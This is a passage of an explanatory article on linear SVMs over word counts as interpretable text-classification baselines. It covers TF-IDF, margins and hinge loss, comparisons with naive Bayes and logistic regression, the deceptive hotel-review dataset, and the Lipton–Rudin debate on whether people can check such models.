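# Linear support vector machines on word counts as interpretable baselines for text classification

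## What is a bag-of-words classifier, and why is it still used as a baseline?

A bag-of-words classifier sorts texts into categories by the words they contain and how often each occurs, ignoring word order. The most common kind is linear. Each word in its vocabulary has a numerical weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text. The sign of the total gives the category. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is one method of finding good weights from examples. The approach dates from the 1990s, and neural networks now beat it on most benchmarks, but researchers still use it as a baseline, a simple method they compare with a complex one to see how much the complexity adds.

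Some people also choose a bag-of-words classifier because it is supposedly easier to check than a neural network. Checking can mean predicting what a model will output, noticing when it is wrong, or finding and correcting a bad rule inside it. A model could be good for one of these and poor for the others.

### Sorting texts and scoring the result

Text classification means giving a text a label from a fixed set: spam or not spam, politics or sport, favourable or hostile review. Smith describes the usual method in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing (CSE 490U)* (2017). Human experts label some texts, a learning algorithm builds a classifier from them, and the classifier then labels any number of new texts. Experimenters split the labelled texts into a training set, which the algorithm learns from, and a test set, which they don't use until the end. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook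 chapter *Evaluation of text classification* (2008) warns that an experimenter who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on the test set has tuned the classifier to that set, and should expect much lower accuracy on new texts.

Accuracy is the share of test texts that get the right label. It misleads when one class is rare. If 1% of messages are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate. For such cases, researchers use precision (of the texts given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the texts that should have the label, the share that get it), and combine the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

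There are two ways to average F1 over several classes. Macro-F1 is the mean of the classes' F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before computing F1, so large classes dominate. For example, using numbers from the same chapter, suppose a classifier finds 10 of the 20 texts in a small class and 90 of the 100 in a large one, with 10 false alarms in each. F1 is 0.5 for the small class and 0.9 for the large one, so macro-F1 is 0.7 and micro-F1 is about 0.83. When every text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

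### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A bag-of-words model represents the sentence "The room was clean, the lobby was not" as a list of counts: *the* 2, *was* 2, *room* 1, *clean* 1, *lobby* 1, *not* 1, and zero for every other word in the vocabulary. Nearly all the counts are zero. *Feature extraction*, in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, estimates that 10,000 short texts such as emails will contain about 100,000 distinct words in total, while each text uses between 100 and 1,000 of them. The classifier ignores any word that never occurred in the training texts, because the list has no place for it.

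Raw counts give too much room to words like *the*. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that shrinks as the word turns up in more documents. In scikit-learn's default version the factor is

idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

where n is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) the number that contain the word t. The software then divides every value by the length of the whole vector (the square root of the sum of the squares), so that long texts do not get large values merely for being long. For an imaginary collection of 999 hotel reviews, the sentence comes out like this:

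| Word | Count | Reviews containing it | idf | Count × idf | After length scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 999 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| was | 2 | 799 | 1.22 | 2.45 | 0.39 |
| room | 1 | 499 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.27 |
| not | 1 | 399 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.31 |
| clean | 1 | 199 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 0.42 |
| lobby | 1 | 49 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.64 |

*Lobby*, which occurs once, now has twice the value of *the*, which occurs twice.

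Swapping the room and the lobby gives "The lobby was clean, the room was not." The difference would matter to a guest, but the six numbers are identical. The list includes the word *not* but doesn't record what it negates, and *clean* has the same value whether the room or the lobby was dirty.

The usual fix is to count pairs of neighbouring words as well. The Stanford NLP Group's *Term frequency and weighting* gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which have the same word counts. Counting pairs distinguishes them, since only the first contains "Mary is". Pairs don't help with the sentence about the room and the lobby, because both versions contain the same seven pairs. Only runs of three words, such as "room was clean", tell them apart. Longer runs make the vocabulary much larger, and most of them are too rare to learn anything from.

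### The score

A linear classifier turns the list of numbers into a decision with one formula:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the list of word values for one text, w is the list of weights, d is the size of the vocabulary, and b is a constant that is the same for every text. The classifier multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds b. If the total is above zero, the text goes in one class, and if it is below zero, in the other. With more than two classes, it is common to use one such formula per class.

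Suppose a classifier separates genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, and a positive score means genuine. *Lobby* has a weight of 0.8, *clean* has a weight of −0.5, the other four words have weights of zero, and b is −0.1. The sentence above then scores 0.64 × 0.8 − 0.42 × 0.5 − 0.1, or about 0.20, so the classifier labels it genuine. *Lobby* contributed 0.51 and *clean* −0.21, and these contributions plus b add up exactly to the score, apart from rounding. Training an SVM sets the weights to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible.

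Neural language models, unlike bag-of-words classifiers, read a text as a sequence. The numbers that represent a word depend on the words around it, so *clean* after *not* can have different numbers from *clean* alone. Scherp, Diera and colleagues divide these models into two families in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022, since extended to cover work up to May 2026). Models like BERT first learn to fill in hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples of the task. Large language models like the GPT series learn to predict the next word and are usually much bigger. They can classify a text from an instruction in the prompt, with a few examples or none, and need no further training. In both families, the model gets from the words to the label through many layers of calculation, and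 no single number measures how much a word contributes.

### From standard method to baseline

Thorsten Joachims made the case for using SVMs on text in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), when SVMs were still new. Text gives a learning algorithm ten thousand features or more, and researchers usually discarded most of them before training to keep the algorithm from fitting chance patterns in the data. Joachims argued that few of the features were irrelevant. He ranked the 9,962 words in a collection of Reuters news stories by how much each one revealed about whether a story concerned company acquisitions. Naive Bayes, an older method, did much better than chance even when he trained it on only the lowest-ranked words.

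A good text classifier should combine many weak clues. An SVM can do this because its protection against overfitting depends on the width of the gap between the classes, not on the number of features. Joachims added that each document uses only a few of the available words, and that related algorithms were known to do well on such data. He also found that a flat boundary, defined by a weighted sum, could separate most of the categories in his data perfectly.

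The results supported his claim. On medical abstracts sorted into 23 disease categories, SVMs scored about 66 on a measure that balances precision and recall, against 59.1 for the best of four older methods and 50.0 for a decision tree. Those SVMs had curved boundaries, but according to Smith, SVMs with flat boundaries became the norm in language processing. This is roughly what one would expect if flat boundaries already separate most text categories.

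For well over a decade, linear SVMs on word counts were the standard that new text classifiers had to beat. Sebastiani's survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* (2002) placed SVMs in the top group, together with boosting, regression and example-based methods. The Stanford textbook's figures for 90 Reuters categories give a linear SVM a micro-F1 of 89, against 80 for naive Bayes. On macro-F1, which weights all categories equally, the SVM scored 60 and naive Bayes 47, although the much simpler nearest-neighbour method also scored 60. In January 2017, the year before BERT appeared, Smith's slides for students still described the advantage of neural networks as "not clear" when linear models were tuned equally carefully.

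Many researchers have stopped running linear models at all. In *Linear Classifier* (2023), Lin, Chen and colleagues object to the habit of training BERT for a few passes over the data and deploying the result. BERT performs at its best only when it is applied properly, and mistakes are hard to notice without a quick second result for comparison. Scherp and colleagues find the same neglect across the literature, and report that published accuracies for the same BERT model on the same dataset differ by up to 13 points. With differences that large, a new method can look like progress because the old one was run badly. A linear model is harder to run badly and takes very little compute. *Baszta* (2026), a project on detecting unsafe Polish text, uses a linear model that trains in seconds on an ordinary processor as a "floor" for its neural model.

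The practice is alive in current work. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*, a competition to spot machine-written text, supplied a linear SVM on TF-IDF features as one of three official baselines, and the 2026 edition lists it again. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets a linear SVM and logistic regression beside four prompted language models. (Logistic regression computes the same kind of weighted sum and differs in how it learns the weights.)

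A baseline can also show that a task is hard. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026), the task is to decide which words spoken by people with aphasia carry correct information. A linear SVM, trained on 924 words with their neighbours and a marker of how severe the speaker's condition was, got 71% right. Its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. A language model that gets 75% right on this task beats the baseline by only four percentage points.

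### The hotel reviews

Experiments on whether people can use these models often use the same dataset. It comes from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), for which Ott, Choi and colleagues needed hotel reviews they knew were fake, so they commissioned them. They paid 400 people a dollar each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing customer review. Each writer saw the hotel's name and website and could submit only once. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels, excluded first-time reviewers as the most likely to post fakes, and matched the two sets for length.

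Two years later Ott, Cardie and Hancock, in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2013), added negative reviews, which brought the total to 800 genuine and 800 invented. The positive genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor. The *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* entry lists six sites for the negative genuine ones, including Expedia and Yelp, though later papers often describe all the genuine reviews as coming from TripAdvisor. It is also uncertain whether all the reviews labelled genuine really are. Kennedy, Walsh and colleagues, in *Fact or Factitious?* (2020), say only that they have "a reasonably low deception rate".

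People are bad at telling fake hotel reviews from real ones. Three student volunteers judged 160 of the favourable reviews and got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. The second called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. A linear SVM on single words reached 88.4% on the full set of 800, and 89.6% with word pairs added, both times on hotels absent from its training data. Kennedy and colleagues got between 86% and 88% from an SVM on all 1,600 reviews, and at best 90.5% from a fine-tuned BERT.

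Ott and colleagues used only linear SVMs so that they could interpret the weights. In their most accurate model, which also used psychological word categories, *location*, *floor*, *bathroom* and *small* were among the features weighted most heavily towards genuine reviews, and *luxury*, *vacation*, *my* and *husband* were among those weighted most heavily towards invented ones. They took this as a sign that liars struggle to make up spatial detail. This is plausible, but the weights would look much the same if people who know a hotel only from its website have fewer spatial details to report.

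In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan used the full dataset to study how people make decisions with a machine's help. They trained a linear SVM on word counts from 80% of the reviews and got 87% accuracy on the rest. They chose this model because Ott and colleagues had found that such a model beat people by a wide margin, and because linear classifiers are "generally considered more interpretable", though they cited no measurement of interpretability.

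## How does a linear SVM learn a weight for each word?

To train a linear SVM is to find the weights w and the constant b that make this quantity as small as possible:

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The sum runs over the training texts, and y is a text's label, +1 for one class (genuine hotel reviews, say) and −1 for the other (invented ones). ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The first term is smaller when the gap between the classes is wider. The second adds a penalty for texts that fall in the gap or on the wrong side of it, and C sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

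### The margin

If one flat boundary separates two classes perfectly, infinitely many others usually do too, each with different word weights. An SVM uses the boundary that is farthest from the nearest texts. The textbook chapter *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents* (2009) gives two reasons for this choice. First, the classification of a text very close to the boundary is almost a guess, and a small change of wording could reverse it. Second, a wide band fits between the classes in fewer positions than a thin line does, so the SVM is less able to fit chance patterns.

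Each text is a point in a space with one dimension per word. A correctly classified text lies at a distance of y(w·x + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary. Doubling w and b doubles every score but doesn't move the boundary, so the scale can be set by convention, with the nearest texts on each side scoring exactly +1 and −1. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, and the margin, the full width of the gap, is 2/‖w‖. The widest margin therefore comes from the weights with the smallest norm ‖w‖. Minimising ½‖w‖² gives the same answer as minimising ‖w‖ and is easier to compute.

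### Hinge loss and C

Some training texts are odd or have the wrong label, and a boundary that fits all of them might be a bad one. The second term therefore allows texts to violate the margin but adds a penalty, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). A genuine review that scores 1.5 has a loss of 0. One that scores 0.4 is on the right side of the boundary but inside the margin, so its loss is 0.6. One that scores −0.5 is on the wrong side, and its loss is 1.5.

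With a larger C, the SVM classifies a few more training texts correctly but has a narrower margin and larger weights. A smaller C keeps the margin wide and lets some texts fall inside it. Accuracy can change little across a wide range of C. In *LIBLINEAR*, Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008) describe widely used software for training linear classifiers. Their guide tests a range of values on messages from 20 online discussion groups, using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set for testing. Accuracy was 69.1% when C was about 0.00003, 84.7% at 1 and 83.8% at 1,024.

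### Two reviews and two words

A case with two features, *chicago* and *bathroom*, is small enough to solve by hand. The invented review mentions Chicago once and no bathroom, so x = (1, 0) and y = −1. The genuine one is the reverse, with x = (0, 1) and y = +1. If neither may break the margin, the conditions are

−(w₁ + b) ≥ 1 and w₂ + b ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that meet the constraints are w₁ = −(1 + b) and w₂ = 1 − b. The sum of their squares is 2 + 2b², which is smallest when b = 0. This gives w = (−1, 1), so *chicago* counts towards invented and *bathroom* counts equally towards genuine. The margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41, which is the widest possible because it equals the distance between the two points.

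This solution holds for any C of 1 or more. If C is 0.5 and b stays at 0, the weights shrink to (−0.5, 0.5). Both reviews are now inside the margin, because leaving them there adds less to the objective than larger weights would. The boundary hasn't moved, so every new review would get the same label as before.

With the original weights, a third review that mentions Chicago twice and a bathroom once scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier labels it invented. Ott and colleagues open their paper with two reviews of the same Chicago hotel, one invented and one genuine. The invented one contains *Chicago* three times and no *bathroom*, so it scores −3. The genuine one contains neither word, so it scores 0, which is on the boundary. LIBLINEAR treats only scores above zero as positive, so it would label this review invented too.

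### Which texts set the weights

Once training has finished, the weights satisfy a simple equation:

w = Σ α y x

Each training text has a number α between 0 and C. α is 0 for texts beyond the margin on the correct side, because they have no hinge loss and would still have none if the boundary moved slightly. α is C for texts inside the margin or on the wrong side, and can be anything from 0 to C for texts exactly on the margin's edge. The texts with α above 0 are the support vectors, which give the method its name.

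In the equation, each genuine support vector that contains a word adds to that word's weight, and each invented one subtracts from it. A word that occurs only in easy texts, which are not support vectors, gets a weight of zero, however strongly it is associated with one class. A word that occurs in a single training text gets a weight of at most C times its value in that text.

Suppose the toy training set gains a genuine review that mentions bathrooms three times, (0, 3). It scores 3, far outside the margin, so the weights stay at (−1, 1). Suppose instead that the added genuine review mentions both words once, (1, 1). The old weights give it a score of 0, which puts it on the decision boundary, so the solution changes. If C is large, the new solution is w = (0, 2) with b = −1. The weight of *Chicago* is now 0 because the invented review and the new genuine one both contain the word and differ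 only in *bathroom*. A word's weight in an SVM therefore depends on the hard cases in the training set, and adding one such case can change it a great deal.

### Training with a million features

The same equation makes training fast. LIBLINEAR's default method goes through the texts one at a time, improving each text's α and updating w to match, which changes only the weights of the words in that text. Fan and colleagues demonstrate this on a collection of 19,996 texts with 1,355,191 features, where each text has about 450 non-zero values on average. Training on four fifths of the collection took under a second, excluding the time to read the file, and the classifier labeled 96.6% of the remaining texts correctly.

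Older, general-purpose SVM software also handles curved boundaries, which makes it slower. In a comparison on National Taiwan University's *LIBLINEAR* project page, a full cross-validation on 20,242 news stories took 2.9 seconds with LIBLINEAR and 345.6 seconds with the same group's general package, with accuracy of about 97% for both. A curved boundary also makes the model harder to interpret. There is generally no single weight per word, because the classifier scores a new text by comparing it with the support vectors.

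### Settings that change the word list

Linear SVMs trained on the same reviews can reach about the same accuracy but produce noticeably different lists of important words, partly because of the penalty on the weights. The formula at the start of this section uses an L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values instead. Shrinking a weight from 0.1 to zero reduces the penalty by 0.1 under L1 but only 0.005 under L2 (half of 0.1 squared), so L2 does little to push a weak word's weight all the way to zero. L2 therefore produces many small weights, while L1 produces only a few non-zero ones.

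Weights of (−1, 1) with b = 0 separate the first two toy reviews, and so do weights of (0, 2) with b = −1, which use only one word. The squared weights add up to 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so L2 penalizes the two-word solution less. The absolute values add up to 2 in both cases, so L1 penalizes them equally. L1 produces a much shorter list of words, but a word may be missing only because another word carries the same information. Fan and colleagues recommend starting with L2 unless the user needs a short list, because L1 usually doesn't improve accuracy.

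The constant b also affects the word weights. LIBLINEAR leaves it out by default, and if a user includes it, the standard setting penalises it like a weight. In the toy set with three reviews, the weight of *chicago* is −1 without b, −0.5 with a penalised b, and 0 with an unpenalised b, while the weight of *bathroom* is 2 in all three cases. Fan and colleagues note that b makes little difference to accuracy when there are many features, and its effect on any one weight should usually be smaller then too. But readers can't tell from the list of weights which setting produced it.

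The choice of features has more obvious effects:

- **Scaling.** If a word's values double, half the weight does the same work, and the penalty on it falls. Raw counts, TF-IDF values and simple presence or absence therefore give different weights. On the 20 discussion groups, Fan and colleagues got 80.4% with raw counts and 84.7% with presence or absence scaled to equal length.
- **Word pairs.** With pairs included, *not clean* has a weight of its own. The effect of *clean* is then spread over the single word and every pair that contains it, so its own weight no longer gives its full effect. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, found that pairs helped in every test of sentiment, where phrases matter. They helped much less with topics, where one keyword is often enough, and runs of three words made results slightly worse.
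- **Stop words.** Many people delete very common words such as *the* and *my* before training. This shortens the list, but in the hotel reviews it would remove *my*, one of the strongest signs of an invented review.

### Many classes and rare labels

The usual way to handle more than two classes is one-versus-rest, which trains one SVM per class, with that class as positive and all the others as negative. With twenty discussion groups, this produces twenty lists of weights. If each text has only one label, it gets the class with the highest score, but if texts can have several labels, each gets every label whose score is above zero.

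A weight in the baseball list shows whether a word separates baseball from the other 19 groups taken together. To see whether the word separates baseball from hockey, a reader has to subtract its weight in the hockey list from its weight in the baseball list. Having a list for every class can also mean a large number of weights. The linear model of Lin and colleagues for a collection of European Union laws has 15 million.

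When a label has fewer than ten examples, the SVM has too little data to learn from. Lin and Lin (2023) explain in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* that the boundary then tends to sit too close to the few positive texts. New texts that deserve the label score below zero and don't get it. The standard remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each label, choosing the one that gives the highest F1 on held-out texts. This raised macro-F1 on five of the six legal datasets that Lin and colleagues tried.

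Tuning the cut-off to maximize F1 can also go badly wrong. F1 is zero whenever a classifier finds no true examples, no matter how few false alarms it raises. A cut-off so low that it catches one true example along with 998 false alarms has an F1 of 0.002, so the tuning procedure picks it over one that catches none. Lin and Lin argue that for rare labels the cut-off should sit just above the highest-scoring negative texts, and they propose smoothing F1 to avoid choosing a cut-off that is far too low.

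Macro-F1 increases the incentive to overpredict rare labels because it counts them as much as common ones. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) considers two labels, one that applies to half the texts and one that applies to a tenth, and classifiers that have learned nothing about either. Predicting the rare label perfectly would raise macro-F1 to 0.84, while predicting the common one perfectly would raise it only to 0.59. When a classifier has learned little about a rare label, assigning that label to many texts maximises macro-F1.

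Moving the cut-off doesn't change the weights, so two classifiers with different cut-offs can have identical word lists and still classify many texts differently. The main alternative, penalizing errors on the rare class more heavily during training, does change the weights.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has the same score, w·x + b, and usually the same penalty on the weights. It replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), the log loss. In this table the score is positive when it is on the correct side:

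| Score for the correct class | Hinge loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 |

The log loss never quite reaches zero, so every training text has some influence on the weights, though easy ones have very little. Log loss also lets us convert the score directly to the probability of the positive class, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Converting an SVM's score to a probability requires fitting a curve.

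On the first two toy reviews, with C at 1, logistic regression gives weights of about (−0.40, 0.40), and the SVM gives (−1, 1), which are larger but in the same proportion. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, and logistic regression is trained by gradient descent with small steps and no penalty, its weights approach the same proportions as those of the widest-margin SVM. They do so extremely slowly, and people normally use a penalty, so in practice the two methods should give similar but not identical weights. Wang and Manning got similar results when they swapped one method for the other.

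### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes computes a weighted sum too, but it learns each weight by counting. The weight of a word is

log(the word's share of all words in positive texts / its share in negative texts)

and b is the log of the ratio of positive to negative texts. It is common to add 1 to every count first, so that no share is zero. In the toy case with two reviews, *chicago* then makes up 1/3 of the genuine words and 2/3 of the invented ones, so its weight is log(1/2), or −0.69, and that of *bathroom* is 0.69. These are the SVM's proportions again.

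Adding the genuine review with both words cuts the weight of *chicago* to zero in the SVM with a free b, because *bathroom* alone can separate the classes. In naive Bayes, the review only changes the counts, and the weight of *chicago* goes from −0.69 to −0.51. Naive Bayes computes each word's weight separately, so if two words always occur together, it counts the same evidence twice.

This matters more in long texts, which have more overlapping words. With single words as features, Wang and Manning got 83.6% accuracy from naive Bayes and 87.0% from an SVM on full-length film reviews. On single sentences from film reviews, naive Bayes did better, with 77.9% to the SVM's 76.2%.

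They then combined the two by multiplying each word's value by its naive Bayes weight and training an SVM on the result. A word that is uninformative under naive Bayes now has a value near zero, so the SVM would need a large weight to make use of it, which training penalizes. They also moved the SVM's weights three quarters of the way towards their average size, which brought the model closer to plain naive Bayes. With word pairs added, the combination reached 91.2% on the long reviews and 79.4% on the sentences, better than either method alone. It is still a linear classifier, and multiplying the two sets of weights together gives one number per word.

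### What carries over from one method to another

The experiments on people use all three methods. Most findings about linear SVMs should hold for logistic regression and vice versa, since the two share a formula and tend to give similar weights. The exception is any study that showed people the model's probabilities, such as "88% likely", because a raw SVM score is not a probability.

Some findings about linear SVMs apply to naive Bayes, because its score is also an exact sum of contributions. A person sees the same kind of display, and changing a weight has the same kind of effect. But findings about which words get large weights don't transfer safely. Neither do findings about correcting the model, because a person can recompute a naive Bayes weight from a few word counts, while recomputing an SVM weight requires training the whole model again.

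## Why would a simple model be easier for people to check?

The claim that people can check a linear word-count model more easily than a neural network depends on five premises:

1. The explanation is the model itself, so it can't misreport what the model computes.
2. Each part of the model, a word and its weight, means something to a reader.
3. A person can take in enough of the model to follow it.
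4. Following the model lets the person catch its errors.
5. Using the model costs little accuracy.

Every linear classifier satisfies the first premise, because its score is exactly the sum of the contributions and the constant. Whether the other premises hold depends on the size of the model, the features, the task and the person. People who call linear models interpretable often don't say which premise they mean. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that many papers use the word without defining it.

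### Explaining a black box with a second model

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand directly. The common alternative is to use a black box, a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and train a second model to explain it.

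Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second model partly because the two must differ somewhere. If they always matched, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Even a second model that predicts the black box's outputs well may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Rudin adds that using a second model to explain a black box leaves people with two models to troubleshoot.

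Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, made the opposing case in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). LIME explains one prediction at a time by fitting a small linear model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. They argued that an explanation only has to be right near the text in question, not across the whole model. Developers can then use the most accurate model available, and replace it later without teaching users to read a new kind of explanation. The paper concedes that some fields may need exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons.

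In one of their own examples, they applied LIME to a neural network that had correctly labelled "This is not bad." as positive. The explanation gave positive weight to both *not* and *bad*. It usefully points to the right two words, but it is false if read literally, because only the combination made the network's answer positive.

More recent evidence favours explaining black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how much of a task an explanation conveys by building a new predictor from the explanations. It scores predictors by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input scored 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP, another popular explanation method, scored 0.895. On these figures, a user could keep the black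 box's extra accuracy and learn almost as much from the explanations as from the interpretable model.

This doesn't answer the COMPAS objection, since a predictor can score well while using the wrong inputs. The paper acknowledges this, and also that an explanation can be informative without being comprehensible. But it does mean that defenders of simple models need to say what people gain from exactness.

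### What Lipton means by transparency

Lipton's paper took aim at the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. It divides transparency into three properties:

- **Simulatability.** A person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
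- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always arrives at one solution.

Linear SVMs do well on algorithmic transparency. With the usual L2 penalty, only one set of weights minimises the training objective. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses linear classifiers on TF-IDF features partly because repeated runs give bit-identical results. This is useful because the audit covers 20 experimental conditions in which differences of about 0.01 matter. But while reproducibility helps the researcher who trains the model, it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the model's classification of one review.

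Word counts look best on decomposability. Lipton objects that linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete with neural networks, and nobody can say what a weight on such a feature means. Word counts avoid this problem because each weight belongs to a word that anyone can read. Developers lose some of this advantage when they add features such as the psychological word categories in Ott and colleagues' best model. Length scaling reduces it a little more, because a word's value then depends on all the other words in the text. For example, *clean* has one weight, but it contributes less to a long review than to a short one.

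A reader can also understand a word without understanding its weight. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) trains a linear SVM to sort texts into four classes, one of which is alternative science, such as homeopathy. As one would expect, *herbal* has a high weight for that class, 0.73, but *university* and *journal* both have weights of 0.7. Perhaps such texts often mention academic credentials, or perhaps the weights reflect where the texts came from. The weights alone don't show which explanation is right. In Lipton's medical example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A later section covers these statistical problems.

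*Four Shades of Life Sciences* calls word-count models preferable to large language models for explainability because they are easier to explain to users. This is probably right if explaining means describing how the model works, since multiplying and adding take only a minute to describe. It is less clear that this description helps the user do anything with a particular model.

### Working through 10,000 weights

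Lipton argues that a linear model with very many features is not simulatable, meaning that a person could not work through its calculations in a reasonable time. If a classifier has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, reading its weights at two seconds each takes about five and a half hours, and nobody would remember them all afterwards. Doing all 10,000 multiplications for one text, at ten seconds each, takes about 28 hours.

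Nearly all of those multiplications are by zero, though, and can be skipped. Lai and Tan print a guest's review praising the Swissotel in Chicago that has 66 words, 53 of them distinct. A review of 150 words might have about 100 distinct words. If it takes 30 seconds to look up a weight, multiply it by the word's value and add the result to a running total, the whole review takes 50 minutes. That is tedious but possible, whereas nobody could work through a neural network with millions of parameters by hand.

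According to Lipton, simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the amount of computation behind one prediction. A linear word-count model does far better on the second measure. A computer can also do the arithmetic and print the 100 contributions at once, but the reader still has to take in all 100 numbers.

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at a time, give or take two. Lai and Tan accordingly highlighted only the ten most heavily weighted words in each review. But ten words may not account for the decision. Suppose the ten largest contributions add up to 0.6, and the other 90 average −0.01 each. Those 90 add up to −0.9, which brings the total to −0.3, so the classifier gives the opposite label from the one the ten words suggest. If SVMs suit text because they combine many weak clues, as Joachims argued, ten words will often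 be a poor summary.

The linear models that Rudin recommends are much smaller than a 10,000-word SVM. One example is a five-item scorecard for predicting rearrest within three years, with items such as being aged 18 to 24 at release (one point) or 40 or over (minus one point). A judge can add up the points mentally and look up the risk, which runs from 11.9% for a total of −1 to 95.3% for a total of 4. Both models are linear, but only the scorecard fully meets Lipton's definition of simulatability.

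Rudin accepts large models if each decision can be explained briefly. Her example is a lending model made of hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, whatever else is in the file. The bank need only show the applicant one rule that applies. In a linear classifier on words, however, other words can outweigh even a large contribution from *luxury*, so the reader has to look at the rest before knowing whether it mattered.

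People also differ in how much detail they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. They thought it unfeasible to build a model of sentence sentiment that was both accurate and understandable, because the vocabulary is large and words such as *not* interact with others.

### Predicting, noticing and correcting

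Even if a person can follow a model, it still has to be shown that this helps them catch errors. Rudin's main evidence is her own work on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using electrical records dating back to the 1880s. As she recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), complex methods, including SVMs, did no better than logistic regression. The advantage of the logistic regression models was that her team could discuss them with the power company's engineers, whose comments exposed problems in the data. Fixing those problems improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

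Lipton describes a similar case from medicine. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk will see that something is wrong.

In both cases the people already knew what a sensible model should look like, because engineers know about cables and doctors about asthma. Readers of hotel reviews know little about how liars write, which is why they do hardly better than chance. If they see that *luxury* counts towards invented and *floor* towards genuine, they can't tell whether those weights are right. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that "understandable models have understandable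 flaws". That seems true of models in fields the user understands.

The three kinds of checking therefore need different evidence:

| Kind of checking | What the person does | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Says what the model will output for a new text | People predict a linear model better than they predict a neural network with explanations, or a model they know only from example outputs |
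| Noticing errors | Accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones | People reject more of the wrong outputs without also rejecting more of the right ones |
| Correcting | Finds a bad rule and changes it | People find a flaw that the experimenters planted, and their edits improve results on texts without the flaw |

People who classify reviews more accurately with a model's help, or who can predict its output, can't necessarily spot its errors. Suppose people get 55% of reviews right working alone and 87% right after seeing the verdicts of a model that is itself 87% accurate. They may have accepted every verdict and noticed none of the errors. Someone who has learned that the word *luxury* counts towards the label "invented" can predict the model's output for a review that repeats the word, and still have no idea when that output is wrong.

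Exactness probably matters most when people want to correct a model. Someone who changes the weight of *luxury* in a linear classifier knows exactly how every score will change, but someone who learns from LIME that a network relied on *luxury* has no such weight to change. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that models with visible parts make it easier to act on users' feedback, though they report that people without expertise used LIME's explanations to remove bad features effectively. People may not need an exact explanation to notice a glaring error. Rudin discusses a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", a label for the type of machine, and says that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the problem.

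### When many models fit equally well

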